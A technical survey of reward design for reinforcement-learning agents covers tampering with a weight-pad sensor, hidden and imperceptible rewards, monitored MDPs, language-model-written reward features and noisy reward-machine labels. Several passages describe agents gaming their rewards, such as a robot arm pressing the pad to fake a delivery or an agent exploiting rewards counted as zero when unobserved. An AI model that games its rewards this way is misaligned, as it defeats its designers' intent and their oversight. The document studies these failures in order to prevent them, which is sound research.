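Turner contrasted scores for images with scores for whole histories of the world, such as 1 for every history that leads to something better than the present and 0 for all others. Such a function has no aliasing, but a program with sensors cannot compute it. The program can instead grade a history of readings, which is often better than grading a single reading. A reading of 401 grams on the pad is good evidence of success if the camera has just shown the arm carrying the box to the bin, but not if it has shown the box staying on the table. Turner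 therefore exempted methods in which people judge recordings of longer stretches of behaviour. Still, two histories of the world can produce the same readings throughout, as when the contents of the box break without a sound.

Another proposal in the discussion was to grade the agent's model of the world, which Everitt and colleagues also consider as a defence against tampering. The program could reward the robot according to the probability its belief state assigns to "box in bin". When the arm presses on the pad, the reading is still 401 grams, but the belief also depends on the robot's action. A good model predicts that pressing leaves the box on the table, so the probability of "box in bin" stays near 0, and so does the reward. A reward for beliefs is therefore not "behaviorist", the term *Reward Function Design* uses for reward functions that depend only on what is visible from outside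 the agent.

The proposal splits the designer's task into building an accurate model and identifying the good states in it, and either part can go wrong. If the model doesn't allow for stray tools, a 350-gram wrench on the pad will raise the probability of "box in bin", and the robot will be rewarded for the wrench. Engineers who write the model by hand can name a variable "box in bin", but a model learned by a neural network has no such names, so someone has to find out which of its internal patterns corresponds to a box in a bin.

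The standard test case for this problem is an agent meant to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. A sceptic in the discussion knew of no fundamental progress towards such an agent, and doubted that its goal had a simple description. An optimist replied that researchers had already found human concepts in trained networks, such as a "sentiment neuron" in an OpenAI model.

They disagreed mainly about the edges of the concept. An agent that searches hard for whatever scores highest as "diamond" may find something the network misclassifies. Image classifiers have this weakness. A change too small for a person to notice can switch the label, and if a program keeps adjusting an image to raise its score for some label, the result is often bizarre. The optimist thought researchers could overcome this, at least partly, by training classifiers to resist such changes and by having the agent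 track how uncertain each label is. The optimist also expected some errors to be mild. If the learned concept covered only stones with the typical diamond shape, the agent would not build planets of pure carbon, but it would still make a lot of diamonds.

That example is reassuring because the concept is too narrow. If it were broad enough to include cut glass, the agent would make glass wherever glass was easier to make.

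Turner later proposed a way to avoid locating the concept. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the designer starts with a large future model that has already learned about the world, including a good deal about diamonds, from several kinds of data. The model learns to control a robot by imitating people, and then gets a reward whenever it goes near diamonds. Training is meant to attach the robot's behaviour to the diamond concept the model already has. Turner has argued that if this works, that part of the problem is solved for good, whereas a more robust reward model can always be exploited in another way. But the reward still has to go to the right objects during training. If the training rooms contained glass replicas and the program rewarded the robot for approaching them, training could strengthen a concept of shiny stones instead.

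### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

A designer can also define the reward on the hidden state and accept that the agent won't receive it as a signal. People often pursue goals like this. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result.

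Kosoy shows that an agent cannot always learn to pursue a hidden reward, even if it knows exactly how much each state is worth. In the example, the agent starts in a state with reward ½ and has two actions, a₊ and a₋. It knows that one of them always leads to the state s₊, with reward 1, and the other to s₋, with reward 0, but it does not know which is which:

| | Action a₊ leads to | Action a₋ leads to |
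|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis T₊ | s₊ (reward 1) | s₋ (reward 0) |
| Hypothesis T₋ | s₋ (reward 0) | s₊ (reward 1) |

All three states give the same reading, so nothing the agent does can provide evidence for either hypothesis. No mistake in this environment is irreversible, because the agent can move to the better state at any step, but it cannot find out which action would take it there.

If both hypotheses are equally likely, the expected reward is ½ at every step for every policy. The expected return is therefore

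½ × 1 / (1 − γ),

which is 10 for γ = 0.95. Judged by expected reward, every policy is optimal. Regret gives a different verdict. It is the difference between the agent's expected return and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the beginning. The reference agent gets ½ in the starting state and 1 at every later step, for a total of

½ + γ / (1 − γ),

or 19.5, so the regret is 9.5. A more patient agent does no better. As γ approaches 1, the loss stays at about half a point per step, whereas in a problem that the agent can learn, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

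The example is also a hard case for the proposal to reward beliefs. Kosoy considers replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's past actions and readings, and shows that this leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. The regret, however, does change. In the example the replacement reward is always ½, and the reference agent receives it too, even though it knows which state it is in. Both agents therefore have a return of 10, and the regret appears to be zero. A designer who looked only at the replacement reward would not notice that the agent was missing almost half of what it could have earned because it did not know the state.

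### Defining a state by its consequences

According to Kosoy, the problem is that s₊ and s₋ have different rewards even though no experiment could distinguish them. It is as if Alice cared about a deity whose existence had no observable effects. By contrast, someone could go and check on the people Alice's donation helps.

Kosoy therefore defines a state by its observable consequences. An "instrumental state" is a list of the probabilities of all future readings for every course of action. Two states with the same list count as one and must have the same reward. This rules out the example with a₊ and a₋, since its three states merge into one, but it does not give the agent any way to do better.

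Suppose there are two actions, two possible readings ("bright" and "dark") and only one step to predict. An instrumental state is then a pair of numbers (p, q), where p is the chance of "bright" after the first action and q is the chance after the second. Kosoy requires the reward to be affine, which means that the reward of a mixture of states is the corresponding average of their rewards. For example, 0.3p + 0.7q is affine, but p² is not. A state with p = ½ is an even mixture of a state with p = 0 and one with p = 1, so its reward should be ½, but p² gives ¼. Kosoy requires this because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a coin toss between the two states.

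An agent can estimate 0.3p + 0.7q in a single trial. It tosses a coin to choose the action. If the first action produces "bright", the agent records 0.6, if the second one does, it records 1.4, and in all other cases it records 0. The average result is

½ × 0.6p + ½ × 1.4q = 0.3p + 0.7q,

which is exactly the reward.

Kosoy proves that something similar is possible for every reward that is affine and continuous, where continuity roughly means that differences in the distant future have little influence on the reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, there is an experiment that is certain to end, and a way of scoring its outcome between −2 and 2, such that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. This estimate is unbiased, but a single score can be far from the true reward. In the example above, no trial can produce 0.5. The theorem also doesn't guarantee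 that the experiment takes few resources or preserves the state.

Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants to make paperclips. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical manipulators and a few mice that run around causing damage. Outside levers control the manipulators, and sounds from the box give only a rough idea of what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruins whatever they have made. Clippy does best to experiment with the levers and open the shutter now and then to check the results, but keep it closed most of the time so that the paperclips survive.

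A reward for seeing paperclips would lead to a different plan. Clippy would get no reward while the shutter was closed, so it would make some paperclips, open the shutter, destroy them and start again. If the reward is defined on the contents of the box, unseen paperclips count at every step.

An agent can see the full state and still not know its reward. Kosoy describes a robot that has to sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot can see the colour, size and position of every ball, but it has to find out by experiment which metal is heavier. The pad could give the same reading in two states with different rewards, whereas the sorting robot gets a different reading in every state and lacks only the fact that determines each state's reward.

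For problems like the one with the balls, Kosoy proves a bound on regret. The learning algorithm samples a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs an experiment to estimate the reward, and then samples again. As γ approaches 1, the bound on the average regret per step shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when the agent can see its rewards. If 1 − γ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound therefore falls by a factor of about 10, compared with about 32 when rewards are visible. The bound assumes that no mistake is irreversible and that the experiment has a limited average length. Kosoy did not extend it to environments with hidden states.

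The definition can fail to distinguish between outcomes that follow an agent's own destruction. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives the same blank reading forever after it is destroyed, all of those later states have the same future readings, and so the same reward, whether or not the person survived. One possible solution is to let the agent consult an adviser who knows which actions are irreversible, but Kosoy leaves the details for later work.

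It is also unclear how anyone would write such a reward in practice. A designer thinks in terms of one model of the world, with boxes or diamonds in it, and would have to extend the reward to every state the agent might encounter, including states that the model does not contain. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest description, but leaves open whether this would work. The problem of the diamond concept is similar, since it also concerns cases that the designer's examples do not cover.

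### Rewards that the agent sees only sometimes

In many practical cases, an agent can see its reward only part of the time. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that gets feedback from its owner. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the owner still does not want water on the floor. The robot should not conclude that spilling is acceptable when nobody is home.

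A monitored decision process adds a second process, the monitor, to the usual environment, which produces a reward at every step. The monitor has its own states and actions and determines whether the agent sees that reward or only the symbol ⊥, for "not observed". Using the monitor can also reduce the agent's total reward. The agent aims to maximise the total of all rewards, including those it does not see. It sees the state but not always the reward, unlike in a POMDP, where the state is hidden and the standard definition assumes that the reward is available.

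The obvious ways of handling ⊥ do not work. Parisi and colleagues give an example with three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B brings −10 on one move and +2 on the other, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C brings +1 and −1, for a total of 0. The agent can ask to see its reward without penalty. If it counts an unseen reward as 0, it can make the trip between A and B appear to be worth +2 by asking only on the move that brings +2.

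They also tested several learning methods on a 3-by-3 grid with a goal worth 1 and some penalty cells worth −10. The agent lost 0.2 for each step on which it saw the reward. In one version the agent could ask to see the reward at any time, and in another it had to switch the monitor on and off with a button.

| Treatment of an unseen reward | Agent can ask at any time | Agent has to use the button |
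|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Crosses penalty cells without asking, and asks only when it reaches the goal | Presses the button and goes to the goal without avoiding penalty cells |
| Skip the learning step | Asks in every cell, and pays each time | Reaches the goal if the monitor is on, and moves at random if it is off |
| Use the average of rewards seen earlier for the same state and action | Best policy | Best policy |

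The averaging method provably finds the best policy if the agent can get from every state to every other state, the agent can see every reward under some circumstances, and the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the correct reward or none. The pad in the bin is not truthful, because it reports a success when the arm presses on it. The proof therefore covers missing rewards but not false positives.

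An agent might not check its rewards even when it could see all of them. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that anything untested is excellent, then correct the assumption when they see a lower reward. In this corridor the assumption is never corrected, because the agent takes the nearer coin without pushing the button, doesn't see what it is worth, and goes on assuming that both coins are excellent.

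Choosing hypotheses at random according to their probability can fail for the same reason, which helps explain why Kosoy's algorithm sets aside time for experiments. *Beyond Optimism* similarly separates exploring from pursuing reward. When exploring, the agent heads for whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, regardless of reward. In tests against four other exploration methods, only this one found the best policy in the vast majority of runs with every environment and monitor.

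Some rewards may never be visible. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. Their agent assumes the worst about any reward it cannot observe, so it takes the gold and never gets the treasure, even if the treasure is on the left.

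An agent that assumes the worst about everything untested will not explore, so the algorithm spends some episodes only on trying to observe new rewards. The researchers proved the first limit on how many steps such an agent needs before it performs nearly as well as the worst-case assumption allows. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If a monitor works one time in twenty, learning can take about twenty times as long as with a monitor that always works. The method clearly beat the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 test problems and did about equally well on the other five.

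In Kosoy's example with a₊ and a₋, an agent that plans for the worst case would toss a coin at every step. This guarantees an expected reward of ½ per step under either hypothesis, and no policy can guarantee more.

### Guessing the rewards that the agent cannot see

These methods keep a separate record for every state and action, so they can't apply what they learn in one place to another, but a neural network can generalise. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) trained a simulated robot to water eight plants in a room. It received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it could see these rewards only in the left half of the room. A network learned from that half to predict rewards, and the robot used the predictions everywhere.

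The robot watered plants about equally well in both halves. Under the earlier theory, this problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out watering being bad on the right. The network behaved as if plants on the right were like plants on the left, which happened to be true.

In the next experiment the right half also contained cacti, and watering a cactus brought a reward of −1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different in its input. Mohammedalamen and Bowling measure such mistakes by dividing the network's average squared error on unseen rewards by its error on seen ones. The ratio was 1.004 in the room without cacti and more than 2 billion in the room with them. Predicting 1 for a cactus when the true reward is −1 gives a squared error of only 4, so the second ratio is large mainly because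 the error on seen rewards was almost zero. A designer who checked the network against the available rewards would therefore have found it practically perfect.

The last experiment tested a more cautious robot. Both halves now contained cacti, and the right half also contained unfamiliar types of plant. The input described each plant by three digits: 110 for an ordinary plant, 011 for a cactus and other combinations for the new types. The original robot watered type 100 about 4.0 times per episode and ordinary plants in the left half 3.3 times, although the figure for type 100 varied widely between runs. The researchers suspect that the network treated 100 as a kind of super-plant because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code.

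The cautious version used 500 networks trained from different random starting points. All learned from the same visible rewards, but their predictions could differ for unfamiliar plants. At each update, the program drew ten networks and improved the policy according to the most pessimistic one, or the average of the five most pessimistic. The robot then watered type 100 about a fifth as often as before, and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often.

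The method depends on disagreement between the networks. If all 500 wrongly predicted that a new plant needed water, the robot would water it even when following the most pessimistic one. When the networks disagree, the robot avoids the plant without finding out whether it needed water.

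## How designers turn readings into named events

The watering robot received each plant's type as a three-digit code. A robot in a real greenhouse would receive camera images, and a program would have to identify the cacti in them. Labelling functions and rewards on abstract states depend on such a program. Designers build this program by setting thresholds by hand, training classifiers, using general models that compare images with text, or having a language model write the code.

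### Thresholds, classifiers and image-text models

A threshold is the easiest rule to write and inspect, but its value affects what a system learns. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) used a standard simulated task in which a robot has to move its hand to a target, and any position within 5 centimetres counts as success. A robot trained with this rule stopped improving once it got that close, because moving closer brought no more reward.

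A threshold also needs a measured quantity, and few tasks provide one. Lin and colleagues list equipment that earlier robotics projects had added to measure one: a motion sensor on a door handle, scales under the objects, markers for motion-capture cameras, even a second robot arm that held the object so that the program had its position. Rope, cloth and food are much harder to equip because each part can move separately. Most of these projects had the equipment only during training, so the robot could not keep learning from rewards after it left the laboratory.

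A classifier replaces the hand-set rule with one learned from labelled examples. Li and colleagues recorded 2,000 episodes of an agent acting at random in each of three simulated tasks, labelled every step with the true events, and trained neural networks to predict the labels. This took between 103,000 and 3.7 million labelled steps per task. A simulator supplies true labels automatically, but on a real robot they have to come from people or extra sensors. Random behaviour may also differ from what a trained agent will do. An arm moving at random may never press steadily on the pad, which would leave the classifier with no example of a steady press. For two of the tasks, the researchers kept training the networks on data from the agent as it learned.

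Models trained on captioned pictures can label events without any examples from the task. One common kind turns an image and a sentence such as "the box is in the bin" into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The designer can use the score as a reward or choose a cut-off above which the event counts as true. Another kind takes an image and a question and outputs yes or no. Wrong scores do not change the best policy if they serve only as potentials for shaping. That protection is lost when the designer uses the scores directly as the reward, and training then tends to steer the policy towards images that score too high. Such a rule is also hard to inspect in advance. A designer can see that a limit of 300 grams will let a 350-gram wrench through, but cannot tell from a cosine of 0.31 whether the model responded to the box, the bin or the colour of the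 floor.

### Reward features written by a language model

Code written by a language model can be read line by line, like a hand-set threshold, but takes much less work to write. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) builds on this with Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), which produces a complete reward function before any agent has taken a step. This is useful if running a bad policy would be slow or dangerous.

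The first stage is a scripted conversation between two copies of a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One plays a stakeholder, who cares about the outcome, and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and a description, in Python code, of the readings the agent will have. The script takes them through these steps:

1. They list the objectives that people might have for the task.
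2. They discard objectives that the available readings cannot measure.
3. They write a Python function for each remaining objective. It takes a transition and returns a number, called a feature. For a task about pandemic restrictions, the features might be the share of people in a critical condition, the severity of the rules and the hospital capacity.
4. They guess the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach in an episode. A severity from 0 to 4 over 192 steps gives a total between 0 and 768. A feature that records whether something has failed stays at 0 or 1.

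The reward will be a weighted sum of the features, so the second stage of EARS finds the weights, using preferences between imagined trajectories. Each trajectory is only a list of feature totals, drawn at random from the guessed ranges. A question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under milder rules. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

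A two-feature example for the robot with the box shows how the answers narrow down the weights. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward and a delivery adds W, which is unknown. The designer prefers a delivery after 60 steps to giving up after 10, so W − 60 is more than −10, and W is more than 50. The designer also prefers giving up after 10 steps to a delivery after 100, so W is less than 90. Asking the designer to compare giving up after 10 steps with a delivery after 40 would now add no information, because every value of W between 50 and 90 gives the same answer. Asking about a delivery after 80 steps would narrow the range, because the answer depends on whether W is above or below 70.

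EARS chooses its questions on this principle. In one version, it assumes that the answers contain no errors. For each candidate pair, it calculates the largest and smallest difference in return under all weights that fit the earlier answers. If one is positive and the other negative, the pair is still contested, and the program asks about the pair with the widest gap. The other version allows for errors by assuming that the chance of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

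1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are their returns. It trains ten small networks on the answers and asks about the pair on which their predictions vary most.

#### Tests in three simulators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting pandemic restrictions (192 steps per episode), giving insulin to a patient with diabetes (5,760 steps), and controlling self-driving cars on a highway (300 steps). Each task had two "true" rewards for the method to recover. For insulin, one prioritized health and the other prioritized the cost of treatment.

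The score compares how the learned and true rewards rank 500 trajectories from the simulator. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a score of 0.84 means that the learned reward puts 92% of pairs in the right order.

In the most practical test, a language model answered the preference questions after reading a description of the objectives. The alternative, direct prompting, was to give a language model the same description and have it write the whole reward function, weights included. A "realistic" description was what a careful person might write. A "detailed" one came from a language model that had seen the code of the true reward. These are average scores over three runs:

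| True reward | Realistic: direct prompting | Realistic: EARS | Detailed: direct prompting | Detailed: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost first | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, simpler reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The advantage was large only where direct prompting did badly. For the health-first insulin reward, direct prompting scored 0.16 with no description, so even a very detailed description hardly helped.

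Both approaches scored poorly on the two remaining rewards. The harder traffic reward also covers safe distances and smooth driving. With a detailed description, EARS scored 0.20 on it and direct prompting scored 0.17. With a realistic description, direct prompting scored 0.27 and EARS scored lower. The harder pandemic reward adds a penalty for tightening the rules while infections are low, and EARS scored only 0.32 on it with the detailed description. This penalty can be as high as 10, while the penalty for a step under the strictest rules is 0.1. In the realistic description, the agent is told to be "very hesitant" about such a change, and a reader could hardly guess from this that one penalty can be 100 times the other.

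When simulated preferences based on the true reward replaced the language model's answers, the score for this pandemic reward rose to 0.73. The features were therefore adequate, and the weights were the problem. But the simulated preferences came from a model that the researchers had fitted to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring, which may have inflated these results. In this setting, EARS needed far fewer preferences than a standard method that learns a reward from recordings of real trajectories.

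The features themselves helped. When the researchers skipped the first stage and drew imagined values for the raw readings instead, the two insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Many of the raw readings have nothing to do with any objective, and the program wasted its questions on them.

The researchers did not train any agent on the learned rewards, because training was too expensive. The 500 trajectories came from agents training on the true reward, so they are unlikely to include the behaviour that an agent would discover by exploiting an error in the learned one. No people answered the questions either, and it is unclear how well people can compare the imagined trajectories, many of which are physically impossible.

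Asking these questions also will not reveal that a feature is reporting events incorrectly. Suppose the Python function for "delivered" returns 1 whenever the pad reads over 300 grams. An imagined trajectory states only that a delivery took place, so the designer will rightly prefer it to one without a delivery. An arm that presses on the pad will then receive the full reward weight for a delivery. The insulin test could not have exposed such an error either, because its true rewards are themselves defined on the latest blood-sugar reading.

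### From stated objectives to reward terms

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, also end with a weighted sum and preference questions, but they spend more effort deciding what to measure. Their paper is about process and theory, and its method has three steps.

The designer first lists the objectives and asks why each one matters. For a self-driving car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so "minimise time" replaces them. "Avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost". The designer then finds measurable outcomes that stand in for these fundamental objectives, such as the length of the trip in seconds. Some of these measures are rough. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure of collisions, but braking hard to avoid a collision also produces a high value.

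They advise designers to break an objective into more concrete parts if nothing measurable matches it. If an agent could game one measure, they advise adding others, chosen so that the agent can satisfy all of them at once only by doing roughly what the designer wants. EARS, by contrast, drops an objective that the readings cannot measure. A robot whose only sensor is a weight pad would get no feature for broken boxes, and nothing in the finished reward would show that the designer had cared about them.

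The second step uses a graph of what causes what to look for the cheapest set of measurements. An outcome counts as covered if the program measures it, or if it has causes in the graph and all its direct causes are covered. Suppose boxes break only because of a strong grip or a long drop. If opening a box to inspect it costs 10, measuring the grip costs 2 and measuring the height of the drop costs 1, then measuring both causes is cheapest, at a total of 3. A standard algorithm for finding the cheapest cut through a network solves this exactly, even for large graphs.

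This could solve the problem of the broken boxes, but only if the graph includes every way a box can break. If boxes also break when the arm swings them against the bin, and the graph omits this, the program will reward a gentle grip and a short drop even when the contents shatter.

In the third step, each preference question is meant to cut the remaining range of weights roughly in half, as the question about 80 steps did for W. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms, and greater precision adds few more. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never conflict, but this also means that a wrong answer never shows up as a conflict. If a delivery is really worth 60 steps and the designer mistakenly answers that it is worth more than 70, all later questions will concern values between 70 and 90. Correct answers will then push the estimate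 down to 70, and it will stay there. The version of EARS that assumes error-free answers has the same weakness.

### Uncertain labels in tasks with several stages

A wrong label does more damage when later rewards depend on it. Li and colleagues study this with the mining robot, which has to dig up gold and take it to the depot. In the full example, two cells near the robot's side of the grid hold iron pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks like gold. The robot assigns a 0.8 probability of gold to each of the four cells that really hold it, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two pyrite cells.

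The robot's rewards in training are correct because the program computes them from the true labels at the end of each episode. But the robot does not see those labels while it acts, so it has to estimate whether its reward machine, the automaton that tracks progress through the task, has moved from "no gold yet" to "has gold".

The simplest method is a threshold. If the probability of gold is at least 0.5, the robot records that it has found some. This gives the right label in every cell except the one with probability 0.6. After digging there, the robot wrongly records that it has gold and heads for the depot, where the episode ends without a reward. The error persists because the machine has no transition back to "no gold yet".

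It seems better to keep a probability for each machine state. After each step, the new probability of machine state u is

Σ b(u') × P(σ), summed over all u' and σ for which δᵤ(u', σ) = u,

where b(u') is the old probability of machine state u', and P(σ) is the estimated probability that the label set σ holds for the latest step. One dig in the cell with probability 0.3 gives a belief of 0.3 that the robot has gold. After a second dig, the formula gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and after k digs it gives 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

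| Digs in the same cell | Belief from the formula | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

All digs in one cell have the same result, so repeating them provides no new evidence. But the formula treats every dig as a new chance to find gold. As a result, the robot is more confident that it has found gold after five digs in a worthless cell than after one dig in a cell that holds gold.

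In this small grid, the robot can avoid the error by updating its belief only the first time it digs in a cell. This fix does not work with camera images, because no two are exactly alike and a classifier may make the same mistake on all similar ones. Li and colleagues therefore train a network to estimate the machine state directly from the whole history of readings and actions, a method they call temporal dependency modelling. The network can learn that a second dig in the same cell gives no new information, and it does not have to estimate the individual labels.

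They compare the three methods by asking whether each could produce the correct belief after every history, given the best possible network. All three can if the readings reveal the full state, but otherwise only the direct estimate always can. A threshold cannot express a belief of 0.5. The formula fails when later evidence contradicts an earlier guess. Suppose the pad gives an ambiguous reading, and the robot's belief that it has delivered the box rises to 0.5. The camera then shows that the box has been on the table throughout. The correct belief is now 0, but the formula can only move probability forward through the machine, so the belief stays at 0.5 or above.

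The proof for the direct estimate is a single line because the best possible network is one that outputs the correct belief. The result therefore rules out two methods, but it does not guarantee that training will find such a network for the third.

#### What the agents did

The experiments covered the gold task and three harder ones, with eight training runs for each method. In Traffic Light, an agent drives along a road to fetch a package and loses a point when it returns home if it ran a red light. In Kitchen, the agent has to make sure three chores are done, but it can see which ones need doing only once it is in the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar of the colour named in an instruction, out of 18 possible colours. Training took 1 million steps for the gold task and between 10 and 40 million for the others.

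In all four tasks, agents that estimated the machine state directly did about as well as agents that could see the true labels. Agents with a memory but no information about the machine made little progress in any of them. The threshold and the formula worked in some tasks, but each failed completely in one of the tasks with hidden information.

The failures followed from the errors in belief. The miner with the threshold often dug in the 0.6 cell and went straight to the depot. The miner with the formula dug in the same cell again and again. The miner with the direct estimate dug in several different cells, which does improve its chances. In Traffic Light, where the agent has only a forward-facing camera, the agent with the threshold learned to reverse through red lights. In Kitchen, where each chore has a one-in-three chance of needing no work, the agent with the formula often stayed in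 the entrance hall while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

The direct estimate needs a new network for each reward machine and may be inaccurate for events that are rare in the training data. All the methods also rely on correct rewards during training. If the reward program itself had used the 0.5 threshold, it would have rewarded the miner for delivering pyrite, and a better estimate of progress would only have helped the miner earn that reward.

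### The costs of the two kinds of error

False positives and false negatives have different effects when the program that gives the reward makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to move its hand to a target. In some runs, the program turned a fraction of the rewards for success into rewards for failure (false negatives). In others, it did the reverse (false positives). The arm still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

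The average rewards don't make the reason obvious. Let the reward be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let p be the error rate. With false negatives, a success gets 1 − p on average and a failure gets 0. With false positives, a success gets 1 and a failure gets p on average. The difference is 1 − p in both cases, and the best policy is the same as without errors.

What differs is how many of the payments are deserved. An untrained robot fails most of the time, so it gives the program many more chances for a false positive than for a false negative. Suppose that it succeeds on 100 of its first 10,000 steps:

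| Errors | Deserved payments | Undeserved payments |
|---|---|---|
| Program misses half of all successes | 50 | 0 |
| Program pays for 5% of all failures | 100 | 495 |

Every reward in the first case is good evidence about what to do, but 83% of those in the second are undeserved and misleading, even though the error rate is ten times lower. That share falls to about 5% if the robot later succeeds on half of its steps, so these errors are most harmful at the start, when the robot has learned the least.

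The same arithmetic applies to single labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes each detector by its sensitivity, the chance that it detects an event that occurs, and its specificity, the chance that it reports nothing when the event does not occur. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the event is, given the detector's output. In the second row of the table, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 95%, but only one detection in six is correct.

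Lin and colleagues introduced their errors at random, so the arm could not seek them out. Real errors usually have causes, so an agent can repeat them, as the arm does by pressing on the pad. A systematic false negative is less harmful. If the pad misses boxes that lean against the wall, the robot can still earn its reward by laying them flat. This works only if the program recognises some form of success, and even then the policy may be slower than necessary.

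For a label that triggers a penalty, by contrast, missed events are worse than false alarms. If the program misses "red light" or "broken", the agent avoids a penalty it should have received and can learn to repeat the behavior more often. A false alarm reduces the agent's reward but does not encourage harmful behavior, unless alarms are so common that the agent stops trying. A designer setting separate thresholds for "delivered" and "broken" should therefore require strong evidence for "delivered" and accept weak evidence for "broken".

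#### A reward without false positives

Lin and colleagues' program rewards the robot only if the current image is identical to an image of the goal. In continuous space, this essentially never happens, so the robot would never receive a reward. For 45% of its training examples, the program therefore replaces the original goal with the image the robot ended up with at that step, and the robot learns how to reach it. The program also discards examples marked as failures if the robot's own estimates suggest that they were probably successes.

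The method misses nearly all real successes, but the resulting delay is limited. If many positions count as success and the robot can move between any two of them in at most d steps, a robot that aims for the exact position in the goal image will reach a successful position at most d steps later than the best policy would.

In simulation, the robot learned almost as well with rewards from images as with rewards from the true state. The hardest task was to move a rope into a given shape with three pushes. Three other methods, which used networks to judge how similar two images were, all failed at this task. Their agents found positions that scored well without matching the goal. These results come from only two training runs per method.

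The guarantee against false positives assumes that each image comes from exactly one state, so it does not hold under aliasing.

### When a wrong label does no harm

Some labels can be wrong every time without affecting the reward. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, describe a robot in an office with two rows of five cells. It has to bring coffee or water to someone's desk without running into an obstacle. One cell has water, but the sensor always reports coffee there. The reward machine gives a reward for coffee followed by the desk, so the robot gets its reward whichever drink it brings. Since the task accepts either drink, the reward is correct for every possible route.

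If the person wanted only coffee, the same error would matter, because the routes with coffee and with water would produce the same labels and no machine could reward one and not the other. An error is therefore harmless exactly when histories with the same labels should always receive the same rewards.

One wrong label in one cell can fail this test. In another version of the example, the robot has to bring coffee, and the sensor reports an obstacle in an empty cell next to the desk. Two routes of equal length then give the same labels in the same order: coffee, nothing, obstacle, desk. One route passes through the empty cell and should earn a reward of 1, while the other hits a real obstacle and should earn 0. If the machine ignores the obstacle label, it rewards both routes; otherwise it rewards neither. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* defines a machine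 with a rejecting state for failures that the agent cannot repair. If a false alarm puts the machine in this state, the agent gets no reward for the rest of the episode.

Verginis and colleagues use a program to infer the reward machine from the labels and rewards that the robot receives, rather than writing it by hand. This makes some sensor errors harmless. If the sensor always swapped two events, the program would learn a machine with the two names swapped, and the rewards would still be right. A hand-written machine would reward the wrong event in that case.

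When no machine fits the data, the search can keep building larger and larger ones. The program therefore also revises its labels as the robot explores. It applies Bayes' rule to each new detection and treats an event as present if its probability is at least 0.5. Even a sensor that is wrong more often than right is useful, as long as its error rates are known. A sensor provides no information only if it reports an event equally often whether or not the event is there. In tests on 75 floor plans of real houses, the researchers also tried a version that never revised its labels. They had to leave 12 of the plans out of that version's tests because the search for a machine took too long.

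Parać and colleagues also learn the machine, but they penalize mismatches with the recorded episodes instead of forbidding them, so a few wrong labels do not make the machine larger. Their agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines. They assume, however, that the robot always detects correctly when an episode has ended and whether it achieved the goal.

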